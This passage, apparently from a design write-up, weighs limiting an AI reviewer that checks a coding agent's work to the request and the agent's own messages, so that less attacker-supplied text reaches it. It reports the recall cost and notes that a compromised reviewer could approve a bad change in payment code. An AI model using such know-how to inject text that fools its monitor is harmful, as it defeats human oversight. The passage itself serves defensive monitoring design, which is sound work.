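Giving the AI reviewer only the request and the agent's messages would remove most of the untrusted text. Overall recall was about one percentage point lower with this approach than with the map, and recall on task failures was nearly ten points lower. Some risk would remain, because the coding agent might repeat the attacker's words in its own messages. An ordinary program can still use the full record to list which files the agent read, because it only matches text and doesn't follow instructions.

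A sandbox can't stop a compromised AI reviewer from approving a bad change, so for payment code a person should make the final decision and run the refund test even if the reviewer found nothing wrong.
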